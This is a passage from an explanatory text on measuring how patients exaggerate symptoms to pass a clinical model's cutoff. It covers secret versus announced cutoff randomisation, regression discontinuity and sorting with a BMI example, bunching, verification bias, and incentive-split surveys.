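A service that already uses a model could randomise the cutoff instead. The resulting estimate depends on whether patients know about the randomisation. Suppose the service has announced a cutoff of 6, everyone in the manipulation band exaggerates, and it secretly applies a cutoff of 7 to a random half of applicants. Among people who report a 6, comparing the outcomes of those treated and those not treated shows that treatment helps by an average of 1 unit. Since 240 people report a 6, the service would expect a cutoff of 7 to reduce the total benefit by 240 units.

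If it announces the higher cutoff, however, people respond to it and the total *rises* by 160 units. Both results are correct, but the secret experiment estimates the value of treating the people who currently report a 6, while the public one estimates the effect of changing the rule. To estimate the effect of changing the rule, a service would have to announce different cutoffs at different clinics, as in Munro's proposal to test several rules in separate groups. That design assumes that patients know their own clinic's cutoff and don't travel to a clinic with a lower one. The secret experiment assumes that nobody discovers the variation, and patients who did might reasonably object.

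### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

Even without randomisation, a fixed cutoff provides a comparison. A person with a body mass index (BMI) of 29.9 is much like one with a BMI of 30.1, but only the second qualifies for a drug whose cutoff is 30. A regression discontinuity design compares outcomes just above a cutoff $c$ with outcomes just below it:

$$\lim_{x \downarrow c} E[\,Y \mid X = x\,] - \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[\,Y \mid X = x\,].$$

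If everyone above the cutoff gets the drug and nobody below it does, any jump in outcomes at the cutoff is the drug's average effect on people there. The design doesn't directly estimate the drug's effect on people far from the cutoff. It also doesn't directly estimate the effect of deploying the model, because people on both sides of the cutoff faced the same rule.

The crucial assumption is that outcomes would have changed smoothly across the cutoff if nobody had received the drug. This can fail if people place themselves on the side they prefer, which is called sorting. Suppose 500 applicants have a true BMI just below 30 and 500 just above. In each group, half are motivated and would lose 4 kg without the drug, while the others would lose nothing. The drug takes off another 10 kg. If everyone reports their BMI honestly, those above the cutoff get the drug and lose 12 kg on average, while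 those below lose 2 kg, which gives the correct effect of 10 kg.

Now suppose 150 of the motivated people just below the cutoff report a BMI just above it. The 650 people who report a qualifying BMI then include 400 motivated people and lose an average of 12.5 kg. The other 350 include only 100 motivated people and lose an average of 1.1 kg. The apparent effect is 11.3 kg, even if researchers measure everyone's weight loss accurately. Adding more applicants would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

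The same sorting gives an estimate of gaming. If BMI normally varies smoothly, we would expect about 500 people just to each side of the cutoff. Finding 650 above and 350 below suggests that about 150 people, or 30% of those expected just below the cutoff, changed their reported BMI. Economists call such a pile-up at a cutoff bunching.

But bunching can have innocent causes. People round their weight and height, so a BMI of exactly 30 may be common wherever the cutoff is. Applicants near a cutoff may also actually change their weight, which would be improvement if it made them healthier. If people who know they don't qualify never apply, there will be a gap below the cutoff without a matching surplus above it. Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by comparing the distribution with one from a time or place with a different cutoff. They should also use each person's first answers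 where possible, because an app that allows repeated attempts, like the one in São Paulo, lets people start again and change their answers until they qualify.

Patients find it harder to sort themselves around the cutoff when they don't know where it is or how the model combines their answers. A regression discontinuity is then more credible, but bunching is a less useful sign of exaggeration, because patients who exaggerate may end up at many different scores. A smooth distribution of scores therefore doesn't prove that patients answered honestly.

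### Checking what patients report

A service can find out which reports are false by examining a random sample of applicants before treatment begins. The sample must include people the service refused. Feng and colleagues describe verification bias, which arises when a test result affects who gets a definitive examination. A service that examines only the people it accepts can learn how many of them are ill, but not how many ill people it turned away or how many understated their symptoms.

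A fairly small sample can help a service choose a cutoff. In the 1,000-applicant example, a higher cutoff reduces mistakes only if more than about 28% of people in the manipulation band exaggerate. A random sample of 200 applicants would contain about 36 people from the band. If half of them had exaggerated, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points, so the service could be fairly confident that the true share was above 28%. If 30% had exaggerated, the service would need a much larger sample to be as confident.

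Refusals can bias the estimate, as with weighing a pharmacy's customers. Announcing the checks may also deter the behaviour they are meant to measure. And although a nurse can weigh a patient, some features, such as how much pain the patient felt last night, can't be measured independently.

Even when a report can be checked against a measurement, a discrepancy may be an honest error rather than a deliberate misreport. Researchers could separate the two by asking all applicants the same questions, but telling a random half that their answers will decide who gets treatment and the other half that their answers are only for research and won't affect their care. If 40% of the first group and 22% of the second reported a score of at least 6, the incentive would have raised the share by 18 percentage points. Honest mistakes should be about equally common in both groups and so largely cancel out.

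The comparison depends on people believing what the researchers tell them. Someone who suspects that a doctor will see the "research" answers may exaggerate in those too, which would hide some of the gaming. People may also take less care when nothing depends on their answers and forget to mention real symptoms, in which case part of the 18-point difference would come from more thorough answers rather than exaggeration. Examining a random sample from each group would help distinguish false symptoms from forgotten ones. It would also show how many of the people who exaggerated were ill, which the service needs to know before deciding whether to stop the exaggeration.
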